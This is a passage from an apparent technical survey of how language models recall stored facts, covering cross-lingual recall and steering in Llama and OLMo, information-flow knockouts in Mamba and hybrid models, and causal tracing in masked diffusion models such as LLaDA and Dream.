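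To study the earlier failures, the researchers looked at how the relation reaches the last token. At layer 16, an English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top word for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Including five worked examples in the prompt narrowed this gap. The researchers averaged the hidden states from such five-example prompts across all relations and languages, then doubled this average and added it to the hidden states of ordinary prompts at layer 3. More relation words and more correct English answers then appeared in the middle layers.

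Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language where accuracy had been lowest. They also worked better than having the model translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back. But fine-tuning gave higher accuracy overall, and including five examples in the prompt also did better than the vectors.

The repairs show that Llama-3.2-3B contains facts it fails to produce in other languages. They are weaker evidence that successful recall has to pass through English. Worked examples make it clearer what kind of answer the prompt needs, and a vector built from them could do the same in any language. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that produced the most correct English answers, so an increase in those answers was to be expected.

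The reported numbers suggest that many correct answers skip the English step. Suppose 17% of prompts had the right English answer in the middle layers but a wrong final answer, and these were 60.4% of all prompts with the right English answer there. Then about 28% of prompts had the right English answer in the middle layers, and only about 11% also had a right final answer. That is roughly half of the 21.3% that the model answered correctly. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers measured the 60.4% on a test set and the 17% perhaps on all the data.

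### Transferred facts and facts learned separately

Even if a trained model uses shared representations, it could have learned a fact separately from text in each language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using OLMo-7B, an English-centric model whose developers published its training text and intermediate versions. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its object.

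After 400,000 training steps, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall was 0.93. This suggests that the model learns facts mainly by memorisation, and that it usually recalls a fact in Russian because the fact appeared many times in its Russian training text. Most of the learning happened early, with English accuracy reaching about 80% after 50,000 steps.

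To find facts that might have come from English, Liu and colleagues set each language's frequency threshold at the value that best separated correct from incorrect answers. They then looked at facts below the threshold that the model still got right.

| Language | Threshold (documents) | Correct facts below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 7 |
| French | 19 | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 169 |
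| Russian | 370 | 330 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 384 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 209 |

They interpret most of the correct facts below the threshold as transfer from English, where the same facts are usually frequent. During training, the hidden states for these prompts also became more similar to those for their English translations. The similarity was lower for rare facts that the model got wrong. Transfer helped languages written in the Latin alphabet with more kinds of relation, presumably because many names look similar in English. Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but isn't related to English, kept improving for longer than Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet.

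The counts probably overstate transfer. The threshold in Arabic is so high that a fact in 3,000 Arabic documents counts as rare, while a fact in English needs only 108 documents to count as frequent. In a language where the model gets most facts wrong, a very high threshold can score well just by predicting failure nearly every time. The model could have memorised many of the Arabic facts below the threshold from Arabic documents.

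Another problem is that some of the correct facts below the threshold may be guesses, since they are concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion. A model that recognises a name as African can answer "Africa" without having transferred anything from English. Relations such as a product's manufacturer are better evidence of transfer because they are harder to guess, and they also included cases in languages with other alphabets.

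Liu and colleagues didn't test transfer causally. That would require training a model on text in which certain facts appear only in English, then asking it about those facts in other languages. Frequency also doesn't show where the model stores facts, because a model could learn a fact once from English text and again from Russian text, and still update the same weights both times.

### Inconsistent answers

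If languages shared every fact fully, a model would give the same answer to the same question in any language. Liu and colleagues measure consistency with English as

consistency = facts correct in both languages / facts correct in at least one

Suppose a model gets 80% of the facts right in English and 20% in Korean, and the facts it gets right in Korean are all ones it also gets right in English. Its consistency is then only 20/80 = 25%. In OLMo, consistency rose and fell with accuracy in the non-English language, so a low value mostly reflects facts the model fails to answer correctly in that language.

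*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) tested models by asking each question many times, with different wording and two levels of randomness, and compared the full distribution of answers, including wrong ones, between languages. Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B-A3B and Llama 4 Maverick all gave systematically different answers depending on the language. Size helps accuracy more than consistency. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that several models with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. EuroLLM was among the more uneven models, although it is one of the models in which Fierro and colleagues could apply an English function vector to subjects in other languages.

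A shared format therefore does not ensure that a model can recall a fact equally well in every language. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that a model may retrieve a fact in one language but not in another, and that letting it switch languages while answering improves both recall and consistency. Consistency improved more than the gain in accuracy could explain. This agrees with the repairs to Llama-3.2-3B, where the missing facts were often in the model but the prompt failed to retrieve them.

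*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes a different cause. Its hypothesis is that large models have more neurons that respond to a single language, so they process more in separate regions for each language and share less between languages. If so, the problem is too little use of a common representation, and pushing models towards English is only one of several ways to increase that use.

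Training experiments give this idea some support. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 60,000 facts in 12 languages and compared several ways of further training models on it. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set, but not the best consistency. On a multilingual base model, a reinforcement-learning method that pools rewards across languages generalised best to free-form answers and to languages outside the training set. After this training, the models' internal processing also appeared less specialised by language. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the idea that inconsistency comes partly from processing languages too separately.

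## How facts move between tokens in Mamba and other recurrent models

The multilingual experiments blocked or copied states in transformers, where attention carries information from one token to another. In Mamba, a running state carries it instead. Causal tracing found both sites in Mamba-2.8b, but it doesn't show which earlier tokens supply information to the end of the prompt, or in which layers. To find out, researchers had to adapt Geva and colleagues' attention knockout to a model without attention.

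### The recurrence as a set of weights

Recall that Mamba's state-space step computes a running state z and an output s at each token i:

z_i = A_i z_(i−1) + B_i c_i

s_i = C_i z_i + D_i c_i

Here c_i is the token's vector after the short convolution. Each running state contains the previous one, so we can substitute the first equation into itself until z disappears. If q is the token that reads and k is a token at or before it, the result is:

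s_q = D_q c_q + Σ_(k ≤ q) w(q, k) c_k

w(q, k) = C_q A_q A_(q−1) ⋯ A_(k+1) B_k

The output at token q is therefore a weighted sum over itself and all earlier tokens, much like the output of attention. C_q depends on the later token and B_k on the earlier one, so they act like attention's queries and keys. Ameen Ali and colleagues described this attention-like form in 2024, and both of the knockout studies of Mamba build on it. (Endy and colleagues print the indices the other way round, which would make the earlier token read from the later one. The recurrence only runs forward, so this looks like a slip.)

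Unlike a transformer, Mamba doesn't scale its weights to add up to one. Its weights also differ from attention weights because they include the factors A_(k+1) to A_q, which come from the tokens after k, up to and including q. The words between a subject and the end of the prompt can therefore weaken the link between the two.

In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the link from "Tower" to "in" includes three such factors, one each for "is", "located" and "in". If each factor is 0.5 for a given entry of the running state, that entry keeps 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 of what "Tower" wrote into it. If each factor is 0.99, it keeps about 0.97.

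Mamba determines these factors from a fixed part and a part that depends on the token:

A_i = Ā^(Δ_i)

Training fixes Ā for each entry, while the model computes Δ_i from the current token. An entry with Ā = 0.5 loses half its value at a token where Δ is 1. At a token where Δ is 0.1, it keeps 0.93 of its value, and after three such tokens, 0.81. An entry that normally decays quickly can therefore retain information about a subject across a few words if the model gives those words a small Δ.

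### Two ways of blocking the flow

Sen Sharma and colleagues first tried to block the flow of information from a single token k to a later token q in Mamba-2.8b. They subtracted w(q, k) c_k from the output at token q, which removes exactly what the state-space step carries from c_k. But the model could often still use information from token k, both when it copied text and when it recalled facts.

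They attribute this to the convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the convolved vectors at "is", "located" and "in" all contain some of the vector at "Tower". Subtracting the contribution of "Tower" leaves those three copies in place. The copies are also hard to subtract, because a nonlinear function follows the convolution and mixes the four tokens inseparably.

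So they instead took each token they wanted to cut off and replaced the vector that enters the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This prevents later tokens from getting any information specific to that token through the layer, whether by the convolution or by the running state. They did this for ten layers at a time on 700 facts, using the same six relations as in their causal traces, and recorded the relative change in the probability of the answer.

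Blocking "Tower" keeps its information from reaching "is" and "located" as well as "in", so a drop doesn't show which of those tokens needed it. Blocking also changes the output at "Tower" itself, because a token's vector is part of the input to its own state-space step. A drop may therefore mean either that information didn't reach later tokens or that the model couldn't finish processing the subject at "Tower".

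Endy and colleagues returned to single links, setting w(q, k) to zero for every link from a chosen group of tokens to the last prompt token, in nine consecutive layers. In any one layer, this is the same operation as the subtraction that Sen Sharma and colleagues had abandoned. Endy and colleagues report that it works, on the grounds that it reproduces patterns known from attention knockout in transformers.

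The two reports are compatible. A knockout can considerably lower the average probability of an answer even if some information leaks past it and the model still often gets the answer right. But because of the leak, the size of the drop doesn't fully measure how much the last token depends on the subject. The convolution covers four tokens, so it moves information between them, though only over short distances. Endy and colleagues class it among the operations that don't move information between tokens, but acknowledge that their method can't explain its role.

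It seems possible to cut the link from "Tower" to "in" completely within a single layer. An experimenter could compute the layer's state-space output twice, once normally and once with the vector at "Tower" replaced by the average before the convolution, and use the second result only at "in". All other tokens would keep their normal outputs. Neither group reports trying this.

### Subject information arrives about 70% of the way up

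Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking all the subject's tokens lowered the answer's probability in two ranges of layers. The first was at the bottom of the network, where the model has to combine the pieces of a name. The second was at layers 43 to 48 of 64, where they think the model passes information from the subject to later tokens.

Blocking only the last subject token gave a different curve. When the block was in the lowest layers, later layers could partly make up for the damage. The probability dropped when the block was around layers 20 and 21, which Sen Sharma and colleagues take as the point by which Mamba should have recognised the full subject. The relative depth of these layers (0.31 to 0.33) is close to that of the hidden-state peak in GPT-2 XL (0.31). The method's imprecision matters most here, since the drop could come from disturbed processing at the token rather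 than from a blocked link.

Above layer 30, blocking the last subject token had an effect similar to blocking the whole subject, but weaker. This may be because other parts of a name can be more informative. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, most of the information is in the tokens for "Eiffel".

Endy and colleagues tested many more models, on 672 CounterFact facts that their main models all completed correctly. They used three sizes each of Mamba-1 (the original Mamba), its successor Mamba-2 and GPT-2, plus Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model based on Mamba-1. In all of them, cutting the links from the subject to the last token lowered the answer's probability when the cut was made in the upper-middle layers, about 70% of the way through the Mamba models. Three Llama 3 models and two Mistral models showed the same pattern.

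The two methods agree well for Mamba-2.8b. Layers 43 to 48 are at relative depths of 0.67 to 0.75. The methods differ in whether they block the convolution and whether they cut off every later token or only the last, and they use facts from different datasets. The flow at this depth is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

The result also held when Endy and colleagues tested each model on the facts it had completed correctly. Varying the window from 1 to 15 layers changed the size of the effect but not its rough location. A nine-layer window removes 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, which explains why knockouts did much more damage in those models.

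### When the model uses the relation

The two studies seem to disagree about the rest of the prompt.

| Tokens whose information is blocked | Mamba-2.8b, cut off from all later tokens | Mamba models, cut off from the last token | GPT-2, cut off from the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Early layers, then layers 43 to 48 | Upper-middle layers | Upper-middle layers |
| Relation or other non-subject words | Early-middle layers | Late layers | Very early layers, then less and less |
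| First token | Not tested | Little effect | Strong effect |

Sen Sharma and colleagues found that blocking the non-subject words in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%. They concluded that Mamba handles the relation much as GPT does. Endy and colleagues found that the Mamba models depended on the relation only in later layers, whereas GPT-2 depended on it from the start.

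Both results could be correct, because the interventions cut different links. Mamba might first combine "is" and "located" in the early-middle layers, with the last token reading the combined relation only in later layers. Cutting "is" off from all later tokens would then do damage in the early-middle layers, while cutting only the links to the last token would do damage later. In GPT-2, the last token would have to read the relation words directly in the early layers.

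Another possibility is that the convolution makes a token's information enter the running state one position late, as Wang and colleagues found in a small Mamba model. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports evidence of the same shift in layer 39 of another small model, for names already in the prompt. If this also happens with stored facts, some of Mamba-2.8b's stored information about the Eiffel Tower would enter the running state at "is". Endy and colleagues would count the link from "is" to the last token as a link from the relation, but cutting it would also remove information about the subject, in the late layers where that information normally flows.

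This could explain at least part of the late reliance on the relation. To check, researchers could cut the links from the first word after the subject separately from those from the remaining relation words. If most of the effect came from that first word, its links would probably be carrying subject information.

GPT-2 isn't the only transformer that uses the relation early, since Geva and colleagues also found this in GPT-J and Fierro and colleagues found it in XGLM. Endy and colleagues describe the Llama 3 and Mistral models as sharing a pattern distinct from Mamba's. The shared features they list are the late flow of information from the subject, the small role of the last token's link to itself and, in nearly all the models, a strong dependence on the first token, but they don't mention when those models use the relation.

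GPT-2 depends strongly on the first token of the prompt and Mamba doesn't, plausibly because attention weights must add up to one. When no token is useful to an attention component, its weight still has to go somewhere, and in transformers it often goes to the first token. Mamba's weights can all be small at once. The Mamba results are also easier to interpret, because in GPT models losing the first token inflates the effect of blocking the subject, and in Mamba it doesn't.

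### An unexplained rise in the answer's probability

The formula for w(q, k) includes a weight from each token to itself. When Endy and colleagues set this weight to zero for the last prompt token, the answer's probability in Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba first fell as they moved the window up the network, then rose sharply. With the window over the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability rose to nearly 1 for almost every fact, however low it had been before. They traced the rise to the last layer, since setting the weight to zero there alone was enough to cause it.

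No one has explained this effect yet. It is strange because zeroing a weight only removes something, so it can't supply the many different answers to the 672 facts. The information must already be in the hidden state.

The intervention may make the model more confident in whatever answer it already prefers. If a fact has only one competing answer, with a logit 0.5 below the right answer's, the right answer's probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.62. If removing the link multiplied the gap between the logits by ten, that probability would rise to 1 / (1 + e^(−5)), or 0.99. Endy and colleagues tested only facts that the models completed correctly, so the preferred answer was always the right one. If this explanation is right, the probability of the model's wrong answer should rise to nearly 1 on facts that it gets wrong.

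Until someone runs such a test, a change in probability in the last layers of Mamba-1 is poor evidence about how facts flow. Blocking the relation in the last layers of both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 also lowered the probability and then raised it. Mamba-2 didn't show the same reliance on the last token's link to itself, which Endy and colleagues attributed to unspecified differences in architecture.

### Slow and fast features

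In Mamba, each entry of the vector that enters the state-space step has its own recurrence. Endy and colleagues call these entries features. They sorted the features by Ā, the fixed part of their decay, and compared the slowest-decaying third with the fastest-decaying third by cutting the links from the subject to the last token for one group at a time.

Cutting the slow third of the features had nearly the same effect as cutting all of them, while cutting the fast third had little or no effect. This held in Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and the smaller Mamba models. So the slow third, which an experimenter can identify from the weights alone, carries most of the information that reaches the last token from the subject.

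Much of this follows from how quickly the features decay. A feature that keeps half its value at each token has lost 87.5% of it after three tokens, so it can't carry much from "Tower" to "in". The experiment is still informative because a small Δ slows this decay. If Mamba regularly used a small Δ to carry subjects past unimportant words, the fast features would have mattered too. Apparently it doesn't do this enough to affect the answer.

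Cutting slow features and cutting fast features gave similar results for links that start at the relation, the first token or the last token. Relation words are often close to the end of the prompt, so even fast features retain some information about them. The first token is usually the furthest from the end, but Mamba hardly uses it.

Endy and colleagues suggest that developers could safely remove the fast features to make models smaller. The experiment gives little support for that, since it only tested whether these features carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt. The model might still need the fast features to join adjacent pieces of a name or to process the subject at its last token. Testing that would require removing them at the subject and checking whether the model still recalls the fact.

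### Other recurrent models and hybrids

Nobody appears to have published a causal trace or knockout of stored facts in RWKV, xLSTM, gated linear attention, or hybrids such as Jamba, Zamba, Falcon-H1 and Qwen3-Next. Paulo and colleagues studied RWKV, but they tested steering and methods for reading hidden states, not where the model recalls facts.

RWKV would make a useful comparison. In the version that *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) describes, the weight of an earlier token k for a later token q is proportional to

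exp(u_k − (q − 1 − k) r)

where the model computes u_k from token k, and r is a fixed decay rate for each entry. The words in between therefore can't change the rate of decay, as they can in Mamba. RWKV also divides the weights by their sum, as attention does. If this scaling is what makes GPT-2 depend on the first token, a slowly decaying part of RWKV might depend on it too.

Hybrids combine recurrent layers with a smaller number of attention layers. Jamba interleaves the two types and Falcon-H1 runs them side by side (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, 2026). Qwen3-Next has 48 layers and alternates attention with runs of Gated DeltaNet (*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, 2026). Gated DeltaNet is a recurrent layer that stores vectors under keys and partly erases what it stored under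 a similar key before it writes something new. A later word can therefore remove one item from memory while leaving others mostly intact. In the version described in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026), the layer's inputs also pass through a short convolution, so some information would still leak through if a single link between tokens were cut, as it does in Mamba.

In a hybrid model, information about the subject could reach the end of the prompt through attention, a recurrent state or both. Researchers have studied these routes only for information in the prompt. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B a text, kept only the attention layers' memory or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items when they had only the attention memory, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only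 the recurrent state. However, an instruction to answer in a certain language survived almost only in the recurrent state.

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) goes further. It found that hybrids retrieved nearly perfectly with only about 15% of their attention heads, and concludes that the state-space layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Two later studies contradict that conclusion. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. At the final token only, they copied the output of the recurrent layers just below one attention layer from one prompt into another. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases, so the recurrent layers had determined what the attention layer looked up.

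Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, reached a similar conclusion with two-step questions. Given that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, a model must first work out "Alice" to find the ball. In four hybrids, recurrent layers carried this name forward until an attention layer used it to find the place. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid from Nvidia, attention accounted for 95% of the step from name to answer in one version of the task, although only four of its 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. But in some hybrids, recurrent layers above the last attention layer could also look up a fact. Changing the fact in their memory multiplied the odds of the corresponding answer by 1.3 to 2.7.

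A similar division of labour may exist for stored facts, with recurrent layers preparing the relation at the last token and attention using it to read the subject. But the result may not carry over directly, because the lookup tasks require a model to pick one item out of many, which is hard for a compressed state. A prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" contains only one subject, a few tokens back, and Mamba can transfer its information without attention.

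Zeng and colleagues also found that the two abilities develop differently through the layers of Qwen3.5-9B. They removed the upper layers and read the answer from the remaining ones. Accuracy on the lookup task stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, an attention layer, and then jumped. Accuracy on six benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning rose gradually as they kept more layers. With 24 of the 32 layers, the model retained 94% of its above-chance performance on the lookup task but only 47% of its performance on the benchmarks.

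An experimenter could test stored facts in hybrids with existing tools by cutting the attention links from the subject to the last token, then the recurrent links, and then both in the same range of layers. If either cut alone had little effect but both together stopped the model from answering correctly, each route would be a backup for the other. Zeng and colleagues saw similar compensation in the lookup task. Removing the recurrent layers that set up the query reduced the next attention layer's focus on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the entry instead.

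## Models that do not predict from left to right

Mamba, RWKV and the hybrids replace some or all of a transformer's attention but still learn by predicting the next token, so testing them can't show whether that task causes the early site. Masked diffusion models make this test possible because they keep the transformer's attention and MLPs but learn to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides.

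### Learning to fill in masks

For each training text, the procedure draws a random masking rate t between 0 and 1. It replaces each token with a mask with probability t, and the model predicts all the masked tokens at once. The loss is

loss = −(1/t) Σ_i log p(x_i | partly masked text), summed over the masked positions i

The factor 1/t keeps heavily masked texts from dominating training. In a text of 20 tokens, a masking rate t of 0.1 masks about two tokens and a rate of 0.5 masks about ten. Dividing the summed loss by t makes it roughly 20 times the average loss per masked token in both cases.

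To generate text, the model starts from a prompt followed by a block of masks. At each step, it predicts every masked position, keeps the prediction with the highest confidence, and leaves the others masked. Given "Lionel Messi plays for" followed by two masks, it might fill in "Miami" first and then use that word to predict "Inter". A one-token answer needs only one step.

### What the reading-order argument predicts

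The reading-order argument depends on a model being unable to recognise "Michael Jordan" before it reaches "Jordan", and that limit disappears when every token can attend to the tokens on both sides. From the first layer on, attention can carry "Jordan" to the state at "Michael", so either token can represent the full name. Both can also use information from "professionally played", which a left-to-right model can't use at the name because it comes later. The model could even look up the sport at the mask instead of at the name.

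The efficiency argument still partly applies. Predicting several masked tokens may require facts about Jordan, and a model that looks them up once, at his name, can use them for all those predictions. This is a reason to recall the facts somewhere in the name, but not specifically at its end. Training also discourages dependence on a single token, because it masks tokens in names too. Averaged over all masking rates, a name of n tokens stays fully visible in 1/(n + 1) of the training examples, or a third of them for a two-token name.

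If reading order alone explains the early site, the peak at the last subject token should disappear in these models or spread across the subject's name. mT5's encoder showed something like this spread, with MLPs at the first subject token mattering too.

### Reading the answer at a mask

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests this prediction. It mainly compares Llama-3-8B with LLaDA-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B. The second model in each pair is a masked diffusion model with the same number of layers and about the same number of parameters as the first. All four models were further trained to follow instructions.

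Park and Jo added eight masks to the end of each prompt and measured the probability of the answer at the first one. They used eight because the number of masks can change the hidden states at the subject, and a longer block looks more like ordinary generation. They kept only facts with one-token answers and traced a single pass through the network, because several unmasking steps would have mixed the layers' contributions from different steps. Otherwise, they followed the 2022 method.

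In a left-to-right model, the noise added to the subject never reaches earlier tokens, so restoring them can't have any effect. LLaDA's attention is bidirectional, so information about the subject can reach every token of the prompt after one layer. The test's design still fixes the start and end of the path, as it does in Mamba, but LLaDA has many more possible routes between them. A concentrated effect at the last subject token is therefore more informative than it would be in GPT.

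Restoration is also less precise because a clean state at "Jordan" can repair the state at "Michael" in the next layer, which can't happen in a left-to-right model. Noise can also travel from "Michael" to the relation words and then back to "Jordan".

### A shared site with a lower peak

The early site appeared in all four models, at the last subject token in the early to middle layers, and came mainly from MLPs. The late site appeared in the upper layers and came mainly from attention. A figure caption places the late site at the last added mask, which would be odd because the researchers measured the answer at the first. The late site is expected, as it is in left-to-right models, but the early site contradicts the prediction from reading order.

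The early peak was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Tracing tends to give higher peaks for facts that a model predicts with high probability, so Park and Jo grouped the facts by the probability of the correct answer in the clean run. The table gives the height of the early peak in five of their nine groups, as a percentage of the drop in probability caused by the noise.

| Probability of the correct answer | Llama-3-8B | LLaDA-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream-7B |
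|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 71 | 16 | 76 | 34 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 68 | 20 | 74 | 46 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

In all nine groups, the diffusion model had a lower peak than the model it was paired with. LLaDA's peak was 18% to 57% as high as Llama's, and Dream's was 41% to 72% as high as Qwen's. Confidence therefore can't explain the gap. LLaDA was also more confident than Qwen on average (0.54 against 0.49), yet its peak was far lower.

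Park and Jo conclude that the diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. That is plausible, but the method could also produce a low peak, because noise can re-enter a restored state by more routes when attention runs in both directions. In the first pair, Llama 3 also trained on far more text than LLaDA (about 15 trillion tokens against 2.3 trillion), so LLaDA's knowledge may be weaker or less orderly for reasons unrelated to masks.

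They also traced three other diffusion models and their counterparts, pairing LLaDA-1.5 with Llama-3-8B, DiffuLLaMA with Llama-2-7B, and the small DiffuGPT-m with GPT-2 Medium. Five of these six models had their strongest early MLP effect at the last subject token, while DiffuGPT-m had it at the first.

DiffuGPT-m is the exception even though it started from the weights of GPT-2 Medium, where the peak is at the last subject token. Conversion to a diffusion model apparently moved the peak within the name. One possible reason is that GPT-2 depends on a prompt's first token, which often belongs to the subject. If DiffuGPT-m kept that dependence, restoring the first subject token could help for reasons unrelated to the fact. Tracing only prompts that don't begin with the subject would test this.

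### Masking the subject instead of adding noise

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* applies causal tracing to LLaDA and Dream, corrupting the input with masks like those used in training. The clean run masks only the object, and the corrupted run masks the subject as well. The researchers restored all the subject's tokens together, so their results can't show whether the last one differs from the others. But the results show how long the subject's tokens hold the information.

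In LLaDA, restoring the hidden states of the subject's tokens in layers 0 to 8 recovered 0.946 of the effect. When the researchers also held those tokens at their corrupted values in layers 18 to 25, only 0.019 remained. Very little of the restored information therefore reached the answer without passing through the subject's tokens in those layers. This is surprising because the mask can attend to the subject in every layer. Information about the subject apparently moved to the mask late, around layers 25 to 28 of 32. In Mamba-2.8b, the corresponding change came at about layer 46 of 64, slightly earlier relative to the model's depth (0.72 against about 0.8).

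This trace also offers a clue to why the peak is so low in the noise experiment. Restoring a single clean state at the last subject token recovered at most about half of the lost probability in LLaDA, even for the most confident answers, while restoring clean states at all the subject's tokens recovered nearly all of it. That would fit recall spread over the whole name. However, the second experiment also restored nine layers instead of one and used masks instead of noise, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the extra tokens.

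The researchers then reversed the task for 156 facts, masking the subject and leaving the object visible, so that the model had to infer the player from "basketball", for example. The early effect now appeared at the object's tokens, where MLPs in layers 0 to 8 recovered about 0.9. The test partly guarantees an effect there, because the object is the only part of the prompt that differs between the two runs, but it does not guarantee that the same early MLPs will be involved. LLaDA seems to use them for whichever name is visible, even when the answer is to the left of that name.

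### The same place, perhaps a different computation

The early site in LLaDA may have a slightly different function than in GPT. At that site, GPT retrieves attributes of the Eiffel Tower in general, and it selects the city later. In LLaDA, the state at "Tower" can already contain information from "is located in" before the early MLPs process it.

*Factual Access States* argues that this is what happens. In LLaDA, the first layer's attention was the only component that had a large effect when restored alone. Its effect was 0.238, while no single MLP's exceeded about 0.03. The researchers then limited what the subject's tokens could attend to in that layer and repeated the test.

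| What the subject's tokens could read in layer 0 | Effect | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.238 | 100% |
| Only the relation words | 0.199 | 84% |
| Only the subject's own tokens | 0.049 | 21% |
| Only themselves, each token separately | 0.008 | 3% |

The relation words account for most of the effect. If early attention mainly joined the pieces of a name, as it may in GPT-J and Qwen, the third row would be high instead.

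But these numbers are problematic as evidence about recall. In layer 0, attention reads embeddings, and the relation words have the same embeddings in the clean and corrupted runs. What the subject's tokens receive from those words can therefore differ only through the attention weights, which determine how strongly each head attends to each word. Those weights can carry little information about which building or athlete the subject is. Some of the 84% may reflect a more general effect, such as the position holding a name instead of a mask, which could make common answers to the relation more likely. Swapping in a different subject would remove this effect, because both runs would then contain a name.

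Another experiment gives better support for the narrower claim that the subject's state contains the relation. The researchers used hidden states at names as search vectors to find short texts about those names, with four texts per name, one for each relation. When they removed what the first layer's attention carried from the relation words to the name, accuracy in choosing among a name's four texts fell to chance, although the vectors still identified the right name every time. A relation can therefore enter the subject's state in the first layer of a diffusion model. It is less certain how much ordinary recall depends on this, because restoring MLPs 1 to 8 alone recovered 0.781 of the effect in LLaDA.

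### Dream's inheritance from Qwen

*Factual Access States* repeats the trace in Dream on 432 facts and finds the same general pattern. Attention at the subject's tokens had a large effect (about 0.25) in layers 0 to 5 and almost none from layer 6 on. The paper calls Dream "independently trained" and takes the agreement as a sign that the mechanism is not specific to LLaDA.

Park and Jo found a secondary early attention effect in both Dream and Qwen, which they link to Dream having been initialized from Qwen2.5's weights.

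*Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) confirms that Dream has the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B and started from Qwen's weights. Its developers then trained it to predict masked tokens, using 580 billion tokens of data. Qwen had learned from 18 trillion tokens, about 31 times as many, by predicting from left to right.

Ye and colleagues also tried to preserve what Qwen had learned. A left-to-right model uses the state at one position to predict the token at the next. Dream keeps this arrangement and predicts each masked token from the state at the position before it. The state at the last prompt token therefore predicts the first mask after the prompt, and Qwen produces its answer from the same position. The developers also tuned the learning rate, because a high rate quickly destroyed the left-to-right knowledge in the weights and a low rate slowed the learning of the new task.

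Dream is independent of LLaDA in that it doesn't come from LLaDA and its developers trained it on different text, so agreement between the two is evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to one diffusion model. But the reading-order argument depends on independence from left-to-right training, which Dream lacks. Dream started from Qwen, and its early site may be Qwen's, preserved through a relatively short period of further training. DiffuLLaMA has the same limitation, because its developers started from Llama 2.

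Dream could also have inherited its early attention effect from Qwen. Choe and colleagues found such an effect in several Qwen models, and Venkatesh's experiments removing attention heads suggested that layer 0 was the decisive layer in Qwen2.5-7B. The shape of Dream's curve also fits this explanation if the trace used ten-layer windows, as the first trace of LLaDA did. Windows centred before layer 6 would include layer 0 and could therefore reflect its effect, as may also be the case for Qwen's peaks at layers 4 and 5.

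But LLaDA, which was not built from Qwen, also has a strong attention effect in layer 0. Bidirectional attention may by itself make such an effect more likely. Dream could have kept the effect from Qwen, developed it during diffusion training, or both.

Comparing two smaller models could distinguish these possibilities. Ye and colleagues trained two versions of a one-billion-parameter Dream on 200 billion tokens each, one from scratch and one from the weights of LLaMA-3.2-1B. The version that started from LLaMA had a lower loss throughout, so the earlier training still helped at the end. If the early site were much sharper in that version, inheritance would be the likely reason. If both versions had the same site, inheritance would not be needed to explain Dream's resemblance to Qwen.

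### Not necessary, but possibly helpful

LLaDA is the cleaner test of the reading-order argument because its developers trained it from scratch with masks. It has an early MLP site at the last subject token, so the pattern doesn't require left-to-right prediction. The evidence for this currently comes from one lineage, because LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA. Gradients and knockout agreed with tracing in LLaDA, so the result there doesn't depend on a single method.

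The argument may still be right about GPT, but LLaDA uses the same token without being restricted to earlier words, so its use of that token must have another explanation. One possibility is that both kinds of model learn to use the last word of an English name because it is often the most distinctive part, as in "Michael Jordan", or identifies the kind of thing named, as in "Eiffel Tower". Tracing LLaDA on names whose first word is the distinctive one, such as "Windows Media Player", would show whether its peak moves to the first word or stays at the last.

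Dream is the more useful model for the separate question of whether left-to-right prediction concentrates recall at the site. It started with Qwen's weights and ended with a lower peak at every level of confidence, so differences in the original training can't explain the drop. The change of task may have spread recall out, but the new training text could also have lowered the peak, as could noise spreading more easily under bidirectional attention. Training two copies of Qwen on Dream's text, one with masks and one from left to right, would control for the text. Tracing both copies with swapped subjects would avoid the noise, though restored states would still interact with more tokens in the masked copy.

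## Whether edits work at the same places

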